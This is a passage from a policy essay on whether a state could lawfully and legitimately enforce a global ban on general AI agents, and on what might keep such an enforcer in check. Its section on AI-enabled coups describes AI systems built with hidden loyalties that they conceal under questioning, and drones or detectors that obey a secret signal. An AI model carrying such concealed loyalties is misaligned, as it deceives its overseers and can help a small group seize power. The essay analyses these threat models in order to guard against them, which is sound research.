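| Cyber operations | Spy, and perhaps corrupt files | Destroying equipment is a use of force |

If a private company in N were running the mine without the government's knowledge, the consent row would change. N might raid the site itself or ask for help, and the enforcer would not need authority from any other row.

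Whether the lawful measures are enough depends on how much computation is dangerous. N's chips could pass MIRI's limit in little more than a day, before the enforcer could organise any of those measures, but would take about three years to pass Aguirre's cap. In three years the enforcer might persuade P to stop supplying spare parts, or persuade other states to refuse N the engineers and software it needed.

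An unlawful strike would weaken the enforcer's position in other ways. N could lawfully defend itself and ask P for help, and P could then attack the enforcer's forces under the Charter's self-defence provision, which the enforcer had failed to satisfy. States that lent the enforcer bases or intelligence could share legal responsibility, as Völkerrechtsblog argues about states that helped with the strikes on Iran. An enforcer that depends on foreign airfields could also lose access to them if the host states consider its strike illegal. Spain and, at first, Britain restricted military cooperation with the United States over the 2026 war to avoid complicity in a war they considered illegal. According to PBS's *World reacts as U.S.-Israeli attacks on Iran sprawl into regional war*, Britain later let American forces use joint bases, citing Iran's "scorched-earth strategy".

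P's joining the treaty would matter more than any improvement in the enforcer's tools. Under the book's draft, a party may not sell chips to outsiders without authorisation, and must at least not impede reasonable measures against outsiders' projects. If P had joined, its deliveries to N would be violations, and arguably its veto would be too. The other parties could complain to an Executive Council where P had one of 15 votes, and could take countermeasures against P's trade, but they still could not lawfully bomb the mine.

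### Proposals for new law

States could in principle accept a new right to use force against dangerous AI projects. But the right would have to be open to all of them, and the United States would be among the first countries exposed to it, because its companies run many of the largest training runs. China could cite the same right to justify sabotaging a laboratory in California. Buchanan and Keohane note that governments at the World Trade Organization avoid legal arguments that others could later use against them. Similar caution may also help explain why Washington did not rest its legal case for invading Iraq on a right to preventive war.

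Their own proposal would allow preventive force but hold governments accountable for using or opposing it. A state that wanted to strike would sign a contract with a diverse group of other states, present its evidence to the Security Council, and agree to let an impartial body investigate afterwards. If the body found that the state had misrepresented the threat or used too much force, the state would face sanctions. If it found the action justified, the governments that had opposed it would face sanctions. If the Council blocked a strike, the state could take its case to a coalition of democracies with similar rules.

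Buchanan and Keohane also suggest ways to stop a powerful state from ignoring the verdict. The state could deposit money before acting, as the United States and Iran did in the settlement that ended the 1979–1981 hostage crisis. And the Council could agree in advance to treat votes on the investigation as procedural, because procedural votes cannot be vetoed.

Under an AI ban, an enforcer that acted on a false alarm would forfeit money from its deposit. The chips in a site like N's cost about $300 million at 2025 prices. If two-thirds of the enforcer's alarms were false, it would forfeit an average of about $200 million for each site it hit; if 17% were false, about $50 million. A great power could easily afford either sum, so the deposit would also have to cover deaths and wider damage to give the enforcer a reason to be careful.

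The investigation would be harder than in Iraq, where inspectors could look for weapons. Investigators could establish how much computation N had used, but not whether the finished model would have been dangerous. They would probably have to judge the strike by the evidence available beforehand and by an agreed threshold. The penalty for wrongly blocking a strike has a worse flaw, because nobody would be left to impose it if opponents of the ban were mistaken and a general agent killed everyone.

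The philosopher Steven Lee's *A Moral Critique of the Cosmopolitan Institutional Proposal* (2005) objects to the scheme in principle. It argues that a state becomes liable to attack through what it has done, not through aggression that others merely expect. Buchanan and Keohane had pointed to conspiracy law, which punishes people for planning a crime before they carry it out. The comparison works better where a binding rule already forbids the project, because N would then have done wrong by starting it. Another philosopher, John Lango, doubts that preventive war by one state acting alone can satisfy the principles of just war.

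In *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention* (2011), Buchanan and Keohane came to prefer an arrangement in which a state consents in advance to intervention on its own territory, naming the states that could carry it out and what would trigger it. They thought this was already lawful and would threaten sovereignty and challenge the Security Council less than a coalition of democracies would. They had military coups and humanitarian disasters in mind, but an enforcer could adapt the idea by selling advanced chips only to countries that agreed beforehand to inspection and, if they cheated, to the destruction of the hardware. The Vienna Convention voids a treaty that a state signs under threat of force, but not one it signs to obtain chips.

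This would suit small states that want data centres and cannot make chips. It would not work for a great power with its own chip factories, or a state like N with a patron. For those cases Martin and Kelly propose a narrow convention on AGI alone, which the leading AI countries could negotiate first and others could join later, as happened with the Montreal Protocol and the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. Their plan includes reporting and verification duties but does not settle who could use force.

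Advance consent can also be abused. In the 1960 Treaty of Guarantee, Cyprus accepted that Britain, Greece and Turkey could each act alone to restore its constitutional order if joint action proved impossible. Turkey invoked the treaty when it invaded in 1974, after a coup backed by the Greek government. Cyprus denied that the treaty allowed force, and Turkish troops are still in the north of the island.

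## Would other states have reason to accept the enforcer's authority?

Premise 5 also requires that other states have reason to regard enforcement as legitimate, which is separate from whether it is lawful. After NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo in 1999 without the Security Council's approval, an independent international commission called the campaign "illegal but legitimate". An enforcer of the ban might hope for the same verdict.

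*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) defines legitimacy as the right to rule. The people who run a legitimate institution are morally justified in making rules and penalizing violations. Everyone else has a reason to comply, or at least not to interfere, whether or not they approve of a particular rule. For example, someone who joins a club and agrees to its rules has a reason to follow even the ones she thinks are pointless.

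A state can obey another without accepting its right to rule. South Korea gave up its plutonium plant in 1976 to protect its alliance with the United States, whether or not it thought Washington had the right to forbid the plant. Buchanan and Keohane argue that support based on moral reasons is more stable than support based on interest or fear, since interests change and threats are not always credible. A government that obeys the enforcer only out of fear will reconsider once its own tools match the enforcer's.

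### What a right to rule would take

Some lawyers hold that an international institution is legitimate if states created it by the proper legal procedures. Buchanan and Keohane disagree, because many governments abuse their own citizens and so have no legitimacy to give an institution. The first condition in their own standard is that democracies that respect their citizens' rights continue to consent to the institution. Without that consent, there is a strong presumption that it is illegitimate.

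The institution should also avoid persistent violations of basic human rights, provide benefits that no feasible alternative would provide much better, and act in line with its own rules and aims. Outsiders should be able to learn enough to judge whether it meets these standards and to argue for changes. None of these is a strict requirement, but an institution's claim to authority is stronger the more of the first three standards it meets and the more fully it meets them.

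In the earlier example, the enforcer sabotages every flagged site and hits about 20 innocent ones for each covert project. It would fail the human rights test if it kept doing this and people died, and the integrity test if it favoured some states over others. Buchanan and Keohane cite research showing that the International Monetary Fund relaxed its conditions in the 1990s for borrowers with rich and powerful patrons. An enforcer that searched China for hidden data centres but ignored those of its allies would face the same criticism.

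Openness is hard for an enforcer whose advantage lies in secret software. Buchanan and Keohane compare an institution that withholds information to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic inspect the car, so the buyer reasonably assumes the worst. The enforcer has a better reason for secrecy than the seller, because explaining how its tools find hidden sites would help people hide them. It could instead let foreign experts test the tools on sites whose contents the experts already know, so that they learn how often the tools are wrong but not how the tools work.

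Even an enforcer that met Buchanan and Keohane's whole standard might need further justification, because they wrote about bodies such as the World Trade Organization, which generally do not use force. Buchanan and Keohane set aside the stronger authority that states claim at home, which includes a right to coerce people and exclude rival authorities. An enforcer would claim at least the right to coerce.

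### People who never agreed

If the United States were the enforcer, about 96% of the people living under the ban would have no vote in the government that policed it. A treaty would only partly solve this problem. Buchanan and Keohane point out that a weak state's consent to the World Trade Organization is hardly voluntary, because staying out would do it so much harm. Likewise, a small country's consent to inspections would hardly be voluntary if it could get chips no other way.

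The best reply to the objection that other states never consented to the enforcer is that they never consented to the general agent either. A government that builds one exposes people in every other country to its dangers, and those people have no vote there. Buchanan and Keohane argue that requiring every state's consent would give tyrannies a veto. They also would not count a democracy's opposition against an institution meant to prevent unjust wars if that democracy was waging one.

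This justifies some enforcement but doesn't explain why one state should do it. An agency in which the other 96% had a voice would answer the objection better, if it could do the job.

### The same rule for unequal states

The second objection is that the enforcer would keep the strongest narrow AI while forbidding other states to build general agents. An enforcer that obeyed the ban could reply that the same rule applied to every state, since all of them could build better narrow AI but not general agents. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is less equal, because it exempts five states from its ban on acquiring nuclear weapons.

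Enforcing the ban would also affect lawful tools, because the same chips can train a satellite classifier and a general agent. If the enforcer withheld chips to prevent general agents, it would also slow other countries' work on narrow tools and so widen its own lead. China already makes a similar complaint about American policy. In September 2026, its Ministry of Commerce accused the United States of "pursuing technological hegemony in AI, seeking to monopolize computing power", Common Dreams reported.

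The enforcer could answer this charge by selling chips to every state that accepted inspection, including its rivals. It would gain legitimacy by giving up part of the lead that premise 3 relies on.

### Governments that see no danger

Governments agree that enriched uranium can be made into a bomb, but they disagree about whether general agents are dangerous. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology adviser, criticised AI policy that focuses on "safety and speculative risks", according to Mint's *US totally rejects global AI governance*. A state that shares this view would see the ban as a large sacrifice for nothing.

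A state that appointed itself enforcer of the ban could not assume that other governments accepted its authority, and would have to earn that acceptance from those that doubted the danger. One argument for obeying it anyway is that legitimate authority exists partly to settle such disagreements. A driver who thinks a speed limit is too low still has a reason to obey it, but the driver already accepts that the government may set speed limits.

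Independent evidence of the danger might make other states more willing to accept the enforcer's authority. Mint reports that the UN has confirmed all 40 members of a scientific panel on AI, which Secretary-General António Guterres wants to be a counterpart to the UN's climate panel. A warning from this panel would persuade more governments than one from the enforcer's laboratories, especially if those governments suspected the enforcer of exaggerating the danger to protect its lead. But agreement on the facts would not be enough. The climate panel has existed since 1988, and governments still dispute who should cut emissions and by how much.

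### A permanent ranking

The fourth objection is that the ban would lock in the present ranking of powers and deny poorer states the benefits of general agents. Those benefits might be greatest where skilled people are scarce. For example, a country with few doctors could gain more than a rich country from an AI system that did most of a doctor's work.

Both leading powers invoke poorer countries to support their own policies. Kratsios said that focusing on safety "isolates developing countries from full participation in the AI economy". Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun argued in September that exclusive blocs hold back innovation in developing countries, according to Khaama Press' *China warns against AI “fearmongering,” says rivalry threatens global AI governance*.

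Supporters of the ban can argue that it would probably leave the ranking of states by power more open than a race to build general agents would. In a race, the states with the most chips and engineers would probably build the agents first and gain the most from them. Under the ban, poorer countries could still use narrow tools to read X-rays or forecast harvests, as well as language models that answer questions without acting on their own.

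This answer is stronger on the ranking than on the benefits, because nobody knows how much more a safe general agent could do for a poor country. The enforcer's conduct would also matter. Buchanan and Keohane argue that if the World Trade Organization promised all its members the gains from trade but consistently shut out the weaker ones, it would undermine its claim to legitimacy. An enforcer would do the same if it said the ban protected everyone but kept the best medical software for its allies.

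### The case for not waiting

The strongest argument for enforcement without everyone's consent is that one refusal could be fatal. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He argues that if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, many cities would be destroyed even if nearly everyone behaved well.

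His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably prevent serious crimes by individuals or solve global coordination problems, and people and governments have a wide range of motives. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

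In the paper, Bostrom gives AI as one possible black ball. He notes that in a race to build superintelligence, a leading developer might have to choose between launching its system before it is safe and losing its lead to someone more reckless.

Waiting for every state to agree to a ban would let the least cautious government decide for everyone. Bostrom calls a related problem the unilateralist's curse. If many actors can each take a harmful step alone, it becomes likely that one of them will misjudge the danger and take it. If 20 states could each build a dangerous general agent, and each had an independent 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it was safe, there would be a 64% chance that at least one would go ahead.

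Negotiation might also take too long to avert the danger. Bostrom expects hold-outs and domestic opposition to delay some agreements for decades, and by the time one reluctant state is ready to join, another may have changed its mind. He therefore says that, for the purposes of his hypothesis, it would suffice for one superpower to become dominant enough to impose a solution on the rest of the world in a dire emergency. He adds that the power to stabilise the world need not include the power to do so by "fully legitimate means".

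Bostrom's argument for strong global governance is a claim about what would work. He calls the truth of his vulnerable world hypothesis an open question, although he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also largely leaves out the drawbacks of such power, including the chance that a world government falls into the wrong hands. His argument supports strong global governance roughly in proportion to how likely the hypothesis is to be true.

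The economist Robin Hanson, a sceptic of the hypothesis, writes in Overcoming Bias' *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that he has yet to see data showing that small groups are becoming able to do more harm with weapons, germs or hacking. He also worries that reasoning from very unlikely disasters leads to bad policy. A supporter of the ban could reply that past trends in harm would be a poor guide to a technology that does not yet exist. But without the kind of data Hanson wants, an enforcer would have to persuade other governments with arguments and small-scale experiments.

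Buchanan and Keohane also allow that, in an emergency, an institution may be legitimate despite failing one or two of their tests if there is no feasible alternative, if going without it would be bad enough, and if it is able and willing to correct its faults. If Bostrom's argument is sound, the second condition is met. To meet the other two, the enforcer would have to try for an agreement first and be prepared to share control later.

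The unilateralist's curse is a reason to limit who may enforce the ban. The more parties that can act alone, the more likely it is that one of them will act by mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares's draft treaty would let any party act alone. If ten parties each had an independent 5% chance of wrongly concluding that a harmless project was an emergency, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one would attack it.

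### A state that believes its project is safe

Suppose state S, a democracy of 50 million people, is building a general agent to run its hospitals. Its scientists have studied the risks carefully and believe the agent is safe. The enforcer's scientists disagree.

The history of nuclear weapons shows that either side could be right. In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist on the American bomb project, worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations indicated that it would not, and the first test in 1945 confirmed them. In 1954 American scientists predicted that a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo would release the energy of 6 megatons of TNT. The bomb released 15 because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium. Bostrom considers it lucky that the mistake was in the second calculation and not the first.

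A foreign government that bombed the American laboratory in 1945 to save the atmosphere would have acted on a groundless fear. But trusting the 1954 estimate would have been a mistake, because it was off by a factor of 2.5. An enforcer looking at S's calculations could not be sure whether they were right, as in 1945, or wrong, as in 1954.

The table shows the expected number of deaths, which is the chance of failure multiplied by a world population of 8 billion, assuming that a failure would kill everyone.

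| Chance that S's agent kills everyone | Expected deaths worldwide | Expected deaths in S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 800 million | 5 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | 5,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 8 | 0.05 |

If S itself estimates the chance at 1 in 10,000, it might sincerely think the hospitals are worth the risk to its own citizens. But more than 99% of the expected deaths would be in other countries, whose people have no say and could reasonably object even if they accepted S's estimate. If the true chance is 1 in a billion, however, an air strike that killed 30 technicians would do more harm than S's project was expected to do.

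Whether the enforcer may coerce S therefore depends on whose estimate should count. Bostrom says that a state which refused to guard against a pandemic weapon that anyone could use would be a "delinquent member of the international community", even if it refused out of respect for privacy. But everyone in his example knows the weapon works, whereas S disputes that there is any comparable danger.

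S could let outside experts examine its safety case and pause training while they did so. If it refused both, it would be asking other governments to trust a judgement they could not check, and they would have much better reason to support the enforcer. Enforcement without consent is easiest to justify against a state that won't allow an examination.

Enforcement is hardest to justify if S opens its project to outside experts, the experts are divided, and S still wants to continue. If the enforcer's estimate of 1 in 10 is right, letting S go ahead would be indefensible. But S would have done everything a fair procedure could require, and many states would see an attack on S as one country imposing its opinion by force. A rule for such cases would help, such as one that keeps training paused unless most of the experts consider it safe. States would have to accept the rule before anyone knew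 whose project it would stop.

### What governments have said

China objects to American dominance of AI and to arrangements that exclude China. In June 2026 its foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, said that "AI should not be owned by major countries", as quoted in Anadolu's *China rejects AI rivalry, calls for cooperation* (2026). She also promoted China's plan for a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. After the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains in November, Mao said China opposed closed, exclusive groupings and dividing countries along ideological lines, according to VOA (2026).

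The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that China does not oppose international oversight of AI within the UN. China risks little by taking this position, since it has a veto in the Security Council. Still, the position leaves room for a joint arrangement, which China would find easier to accept than enforcement by the United States.

The American government rejects global regulation of AI. In New Delhi, Kratsios said, "We totally reject global governance of AI," and argued that governance "must be local" (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit*, 2026). He warned that restrictions made in the name of safety increase the danger of "tyrannical control". In June, Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, told a meeting of partner countries that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction"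 (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026). Washington would also press the other members of the G20, a group of large economies, not to create new AI oversight bodies (Stan, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*, 2026).

If a later American government decided to enforce the ban, other states could quote these statements back to it. They might ask why the United States insisted on local governance when it opposed rules and global governance when it wanted them. The government would have a good answer if new evidence had changed its mind, but it would have to share that evidence.

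Countries outside the two leading powers have mostly asked for a say in how AI is governed and for access to the technology. In July 2025 the leaders of BRICS, a group that includes Brazil, India and South Africa as well as China and Russia, called for AI governance centred on the UN and for help for developing countries to build their own capacity. Guterres told the New Delhi summit that AI's future "cannot be decided by a handful of countries", according to The Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*. He was speaking for the UN rather than for any government, but his remark applies to a self-appointed enforcer as much as to the companies that now lead the field.

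India also signed the American supply-chain declaration in November, as did Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and others. These governments evidently see advantages in working closely with Washington. But the declaration concerns theft, smuggling and infrastructure security, so signing it did not commit them to accepting American authority over what they may build.

### Would sharing the benefits help?

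The nuclear treaty's offer of peaceful technology is a model for getting states to accept an unequal rule. An enforcer of the AI ban could similarly give other countries narrow AI tools for medicine, farming and science, and the computing power to run them.

The United States already has ways to deliver such help. At New Delhi, Kratsios described an export programme for American AI, new financing through development agencies and a corps of technical volunteers to work in partner countries. None of these depends on a ban, but a later government could offer the same help to states that joined a ban.

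Sharing narrow AI tools would best answer the fourth objection, because poorer countries would get some of what the ban denied them. It would do less to secure consent, since a state that accepts the exchange because it has no acceptable alternative has not consented freely. A government that thinks general agents are safe would still think so, though it might accept good enough tools as compensation.

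The enforcer could give away cancer-detection software without weakening itself much. But if it shared its best programs for breaking into networks, it would soon lose its most important advantage, the superiority it needs to enforce the ban. Other states would notice that it was keeping those programs for itself.

Peaceful technology can also help a violator. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Suppliers responded by forming a group to control exports, and many developing countries saw the group as a cartel. Narrow AI tools would carry less risk than a reactor if the enforcer shared only finished programs. But countries that wanted to train their own tools would need chips. Chips would be the most valuable help the enforcer could give, but they would also require the most inspection because they could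 be used to train a general agent.

States would also have to believe that the help would continue. Kratsios noted that the previous administration's export rules had put India in a "second tier" for access to American AI, until Trump repealed them. Another president could restore such rules. A country that built its hospitals around software hosted in the enforcer's data centres would be vulnerable to any change in the enforcer's policy. It would be safer with copies it could run and repair on its own computers, but then the enforcer could no longer threaten to switch them off.

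The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has kept wide support despite its inequality, and its members agreed in 1995 to extend it indefinitely. But many of them still think the nuclear powers have not kept their side of the bargain, and they complain less about access to reactors than about the promise to disarm. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons for everyone, and none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined it. An AI enforcer that shared its medical tools as promised could still face the same complaint about its enforcement tools.

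## What could keep the enforcer from becoming an unchecked power?

Premise 6 is that someone or something can keep the enforcer from using its position for other purposes. Other purposes are easy to find, because most of its tools also work on targets other than AI projects. Software that exposes a covert project by comparing payments, shipments and job changes could also expose a dissident's supporters or a competitor's unreleased product. A program that wipes a forbidden model could also wipe a newspaper's archive.

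An enforcer could treat other countries well and still become dangerous to its own citizens. A government that wants to jail its opponents or ignore an election normally depends on soldiers, police officers and clerks, some of whom may refuse. If machines did enough of that work, whoever commanded the machines would need fewer people to cooperate.

### Power that nobody has to use

Other states could object to an enforcer even if it never abused its tools. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices at will, without having to consider the other's interests. A slave with a kind master may never be beaten, but he still has to keep the master in a good mood. Pettit later put the point in terms of control, so that a tax office, which interferes with people constantly, does not dominate them if they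 control it through elections and courts.

By this standard, an enforcer that can disable any country's data centres dominates every country that has no share in controlling it, even if it only ever disables covert projects.

Foreign users of American AI experienced a small measure of such power on 12 June 2026. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a government letter ordering the company to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had released Fable 5 only three days earlier. It switched both models off for everyone rather than try to sort customers by nationality.

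The letter cited national security without giving details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company had seen a demonstration, which revealed a few minor software flaws that other public models could also find. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

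Allies reacted quickly. Britain's minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, raised the question of technological sovereignty and pointed to his government's £1.1 billion investment in AI chips, am.ee reported in *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026). A month later, MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, called the order an effective "kill switch". He thought Washington would now struggle to persuade other countries to give up Chinese models, since American ones might be cut off overnight for undisclosed reasons. Pettit's account predicts this reaction, because once people learn that someone has such a power, they plan around it whether or not he uses it again.

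The order was not an abuse on the scale that critics of an enforcer fear. Washington was acting against a company on its own soil, and a government policing the ban would need to be able to shut down a dangerous model within hours. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe deployments. It objected that there was no statutory process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The dispute was therefore about who controls the power, and foreign customers had even less say than Anthropic did.

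Thomas Simpson, another philosopher, objected in 2017 that Pettit's standard is impossible to meet. Any large enough group of people could band together and interfere with anyone, so if the mere ability counts, everyone is always dominated. Someone persuaded by this will ask how likely abuse is instead of whether it is possible. Abuse still seems more likely from the enforcer than from Simpson's crowd, because the crowd would first have to organise itself. The enforcer already has a chain of command, and AI could reduce the number of people in it.

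### People who can refuse

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Citizens got in their way, many soldiers carried out their orders half-heartedly, and 190 legislators reached the chamber and voted to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it said the resistance of citizens and the passivity of soldiers and police had made the quick vote possible. Drones ordered to keep everyone out of the building would have carried out the order without the soldiers' reluctance.

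*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, describes three routes by which AI could help a small group seize power. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to them personally. Someone could build hidden loyalties into systems that others trust. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that is extremely good at things like weapons design, strategy and hacking. The paper mostly concerns AI that outperforms human experts, but parts of all three routes need much less capable AI.

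| Route | What narrow tools could do | What needs general AI |
|---|---|---|
| Personally loyal workforce | Guard buildings, break up crowds, track opponents | Run ministries, write laws, negotiate with waverers |
| Hidden loyalties | Make drones stand down on a secret signal, or make a detector skip certain sites | Conceal a loyalty under questioning and work out when to act on it |
| Sole access | Give one group surveillance and targeting that nobody else has | Plan the whole seizure and adapt when it goes wrong |

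Hacking belongs in the last column too if the 2026 tests are a guide, since general models produced the best public results.

The table partly supports the proposal, because an enforcer that obeyed its own ban could not replace its whole civil service and would still need thousands of people after a coup. But a seizure of power may be over in days, and a drone force can hold the capital for that long without ministries. A few loyal supervisors could also use ordinary language models, which the ban permits, to do much of the paperwork.

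A plot is much more likely to stay intact if it needs fewer people. Suppose each person it needs has an independent 5% chance of refusing and exposing it. A plot that needs 100 people has a 0.6% chance of staying intact, while one that needs 10 has a 60% chance. Real refusals are not independent, since one officer's refusal encourages the next, so a large plot is probably even more fragile than this.

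*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), a critique of an American race to build superintelligence, argues that a superintelligence powerful enough to give a state dominance abroad would also give its controllers unprecedented power at home. A weaker version of this argument applies to an agency that enforces a ban with superior narrow AI. The agency would have the best surveillance in the country and a legal reason for secrecy, and few outsiders would understand its tools.

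Davidson and colleagues recommend, among other things, that developers make AI systems refuse to help with coups, that auditors search the systems for hidden loyalties, and that governments avoid giving one small group sole access. Refusal is hard to build into narrow tools. A broad model might recognise an order to surround a parliament as illegal, but a program that only steers drones lacks the information to do so. Restricting the enforcer to narrow tools makes it less able to seize power in some ways, but it also makes its weapons less likely to refuse an illegal order.

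People would have to be the ones who refuse improper orders. The understanding that Trump and Xi reached at Shenzhen, to keep humans involved in military decisions, would help if it meant involving many people at many points. Under most readings, one colonel approving the movements of a thousand drones would be enough, and a plotter would need to win over only that colonel.

### Why a promise of restraint may start a war

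Even a sincere promise by the enforcer to use its tools only against general agents may not be enough for rivals. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) explains why. War is costly, so there is almost always some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. Rational governments may still fight if neither can be sure that the other will keep to the settlement. This commitment problem divided Baruch and Gromyko in 1946.

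Suppose the enforcer and a rival are disputing something worth 10 a year for ten years, such as influence in a region. Each would lose 10 by going to war, and the winner would take all the remaining value. Today the rival has a 50% chance of winning. In a year, when the enforcer's new tools are ready, that chance will be 20%.

| The rival's position | Calculation | Value to the rival |
|---|---|---|
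| It fights now | 50% of 100, minus 10 | 40 |
| It waits, and the enforcer later exploits its strength | All 10 this year, then 20% of 90, minus 10 | 18 |
| Both sides keep to an equal split for ten years | 50% of 100 | 50 |

Both governments would do better with the equal split than with a war. But after a year the rival could gain only 8 by fighting for the remaining 90, so the enforcer would have no reason to leave it more than 8. The enforcer cannot make up the difference in advance, because it has only this year's 10 to hand over. The rival expects this, so it fights now.

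*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) makes this argument more generally. The side that is growing stronger has to promise the other a share of future gains, and if the shift in power is large and fast enough, the stronger side is certain to want to break that promise later. The rival in the example can distrust the promise without thinking the enforcer wicked, as long as it expects the enforcer to bargain as hard as its position allows.

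A safeguard could prevent the war if the rival trusted it enough. Suppose the rival would get 45, half of the last nine years' value, if the safeguard held, and 8 if it failed. If the rival waits, it also gets all of this year's 10, so it needs to expect another 30 from later years for waiting to be as good as fighting. It will wait only if it thinks the safeguard has at least about a 59% chance of holding.

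Slower change also helps. If the rival's chance of winning fell by 3 percentage points a year instead of 30 at once, the rival could get up to 42.3 by waiting a year, more than the 40 it would get by fighting. The enforcer could keep making offers the rival prefers to war, and after nine years the rival would be nearly as weak as in the first version, without any war. Katzke and Futerman similarly argue that when AI brings military gains gradually, other states can keep up with their own projects, and no one gets a decisive advantage.

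This favours an enforcer with narrow tools over one racing to superintelligence, since satellite analysis and drone fleets tend to improve step by step. The advantage disappears if a single improvement threatens something vital to a rival, such as the secrecy of its missile submarines. The size of the shift is also hard for outsiders to judge when it comes from software. *Rationalist explanations for war* gives private information as the other main reason rational states fight, because governments know more about their own strength than their rivals do and have reasons to mislead them. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that both mechanisms, especially the commitment problem, create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence.

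A rival that fears the enforcer could start a covert project instead of attacking, hoping that a general agent would restore the balance of power. Distrust would then cause the violations that the enforcer exists to prevent. The value of any safeguard therefore depends on whether it would still hold if the enforcer wanted to break it after the balance of power had shifted.

### Separate bodies for finding, judging and striking

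Most countries do not let the police try the people they arrest, and an enforcement system could divide its work in the same way. An international agency would look for violations, a council or court would decide whether the evidence was good enough, and states would use force only after a finding of guilt. By contrast, one government received the report, assessed it and issued the June 2026 order against Anthropic.

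Weapons inspections in Iraq show how a powerful state can get around the division. The Security Council created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) in 1991 to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Governments lent it inspectors, equipment and intelligence, and the United States was an important supplier of all three. Iraq complained for years that the inspectors were spies.

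In early 1999 American newspapers reported that Iraq had been partly right. According to the *Washington Post*, American intelligence services had hidden agents and eavesdropping equipment in the inspection operation for three years without UNSCOM's knowledge. Some of the equipment, in the system that carried pictures from the inspectors' remote cameras, picked up Iraqi military communications that were useful to American planners but mostly unrelated to banned weapons. Rolf Ekéus, the Swedish diplomat who led UNSCOM until 1997, said in 2002 that the Americans had also wanted to know where Saddam Hussein was.

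Part of this had an innocent explanation. UNSCOM itself wanted to intercept Iraqi communications because Iraq was hiding weapons from it, and the units hiding them also guarded Saddam. Anyone listening for the weapons would hear about his movements too. An enforcer would face the same overlap if a government hid its general-agent project inside its intelligence service.

The discovery came too late to protect Iraq. In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed the country for four days, hitting security and command sites as well as suspected weapons facilities. UNSCOM's inspectors had left just before the bombing and never went back. In 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a commission that employed its own staff instead of borrowing them from governments, but Iraq did not admit the new inspectors until November 2002.

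That reform would make it harder for an enforcer to use an AI inspection agency as cover, but the enforcer could still act without the agency. A state with narrow-tool dominance has its own satellites, analysts and aircraft, so it could find a target, judge it guilty and strike without asking anyone. Separation constrains it only where it needs others' cooperation, such as to enter a closed building or use a foreign airfield. Elsewhere, separation makes a breach obvious, but compliance still depends on the enforcer's restraint, just as the Royal Navy obeyed the ruling in *Le Louis* because the British government was willing to lose in court.

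### Two powers with a key each

The ban's rules might require both American and Chinese approval before anyone switched off or attacked a data centre. Britain and the United States had a similar arrangement for the 60 American Thor nuclear missiles that Britain hosted between 1958 and 1963. A British officer's key started the launch and an American officer's key armed the warhead, so neither government could fire a missile alone.

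Joint control meets the test when each side physically holds something that the other needs and cannot replace. One example would be chips that work only when both governments enter their secret codes, provided that neither could extract the other's code. Software is harder to divide because it can be copied. If the United States had helped to build a jointly run satellite classifier, it would probably have a copy or be able to make one, and could then search without its partner. It could also use jointly built cyber weapons alone, since they do not need a partner's missile to carry them.

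A two-key system also lets each holder block enforcement against its own violations. It doesn't protect other countries, which the two holders could dominate if they agreed with each other. The nonproliferation regime that Coe and Vaynman describe, in which the superpowers restrained their own allies and together pressed other countries, came close to this.

A 2026 proposal would spread control of computing power much more widely. An international organisation would gather most of the chips used for frontier AI into a few monitored sites. It could use advanced AI only for limited purposes, such as making AI safe and strengthening defences. A large minority of member states, perhaps 30%, could switch the chips off remotely or force a pause in development against the organisation's wishes. The sites would be in remote places, so that as a last resort a single state could bomb one without killing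 many people. According to the proposal, the system would survive the capture of any one government, or of the organisation itself, because so many parties could independently halt the AI work.

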